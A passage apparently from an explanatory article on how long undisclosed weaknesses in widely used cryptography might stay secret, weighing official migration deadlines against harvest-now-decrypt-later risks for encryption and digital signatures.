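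Most organizations will take longer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has kept its timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. A US executive order from June 2026 sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important government systems and 2035 for the rest. Even under strong security, the secret would have only about a 30 percent chance of lasting until the end of 2030, or about 44 percent if theft were impossible. Secrecy can therefore protect organizations that switch quickly much better than those that wait for the official deadlines.

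Switching does not protect everything, either. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. If the weaknesses affect cryptography that hides messages' content, a state that obtains the methods in 2032 could use them on messages it recorded in 2026. To protect messages that must stay confidential for decades, the methods would have to stay secret for decades. If the weaknesses affect only digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, most of the danger ends when people stop accepting the old signatures. The companies have not said which kind of cryptography is involved, so outsiders can't tell how long the methods must stay secret.
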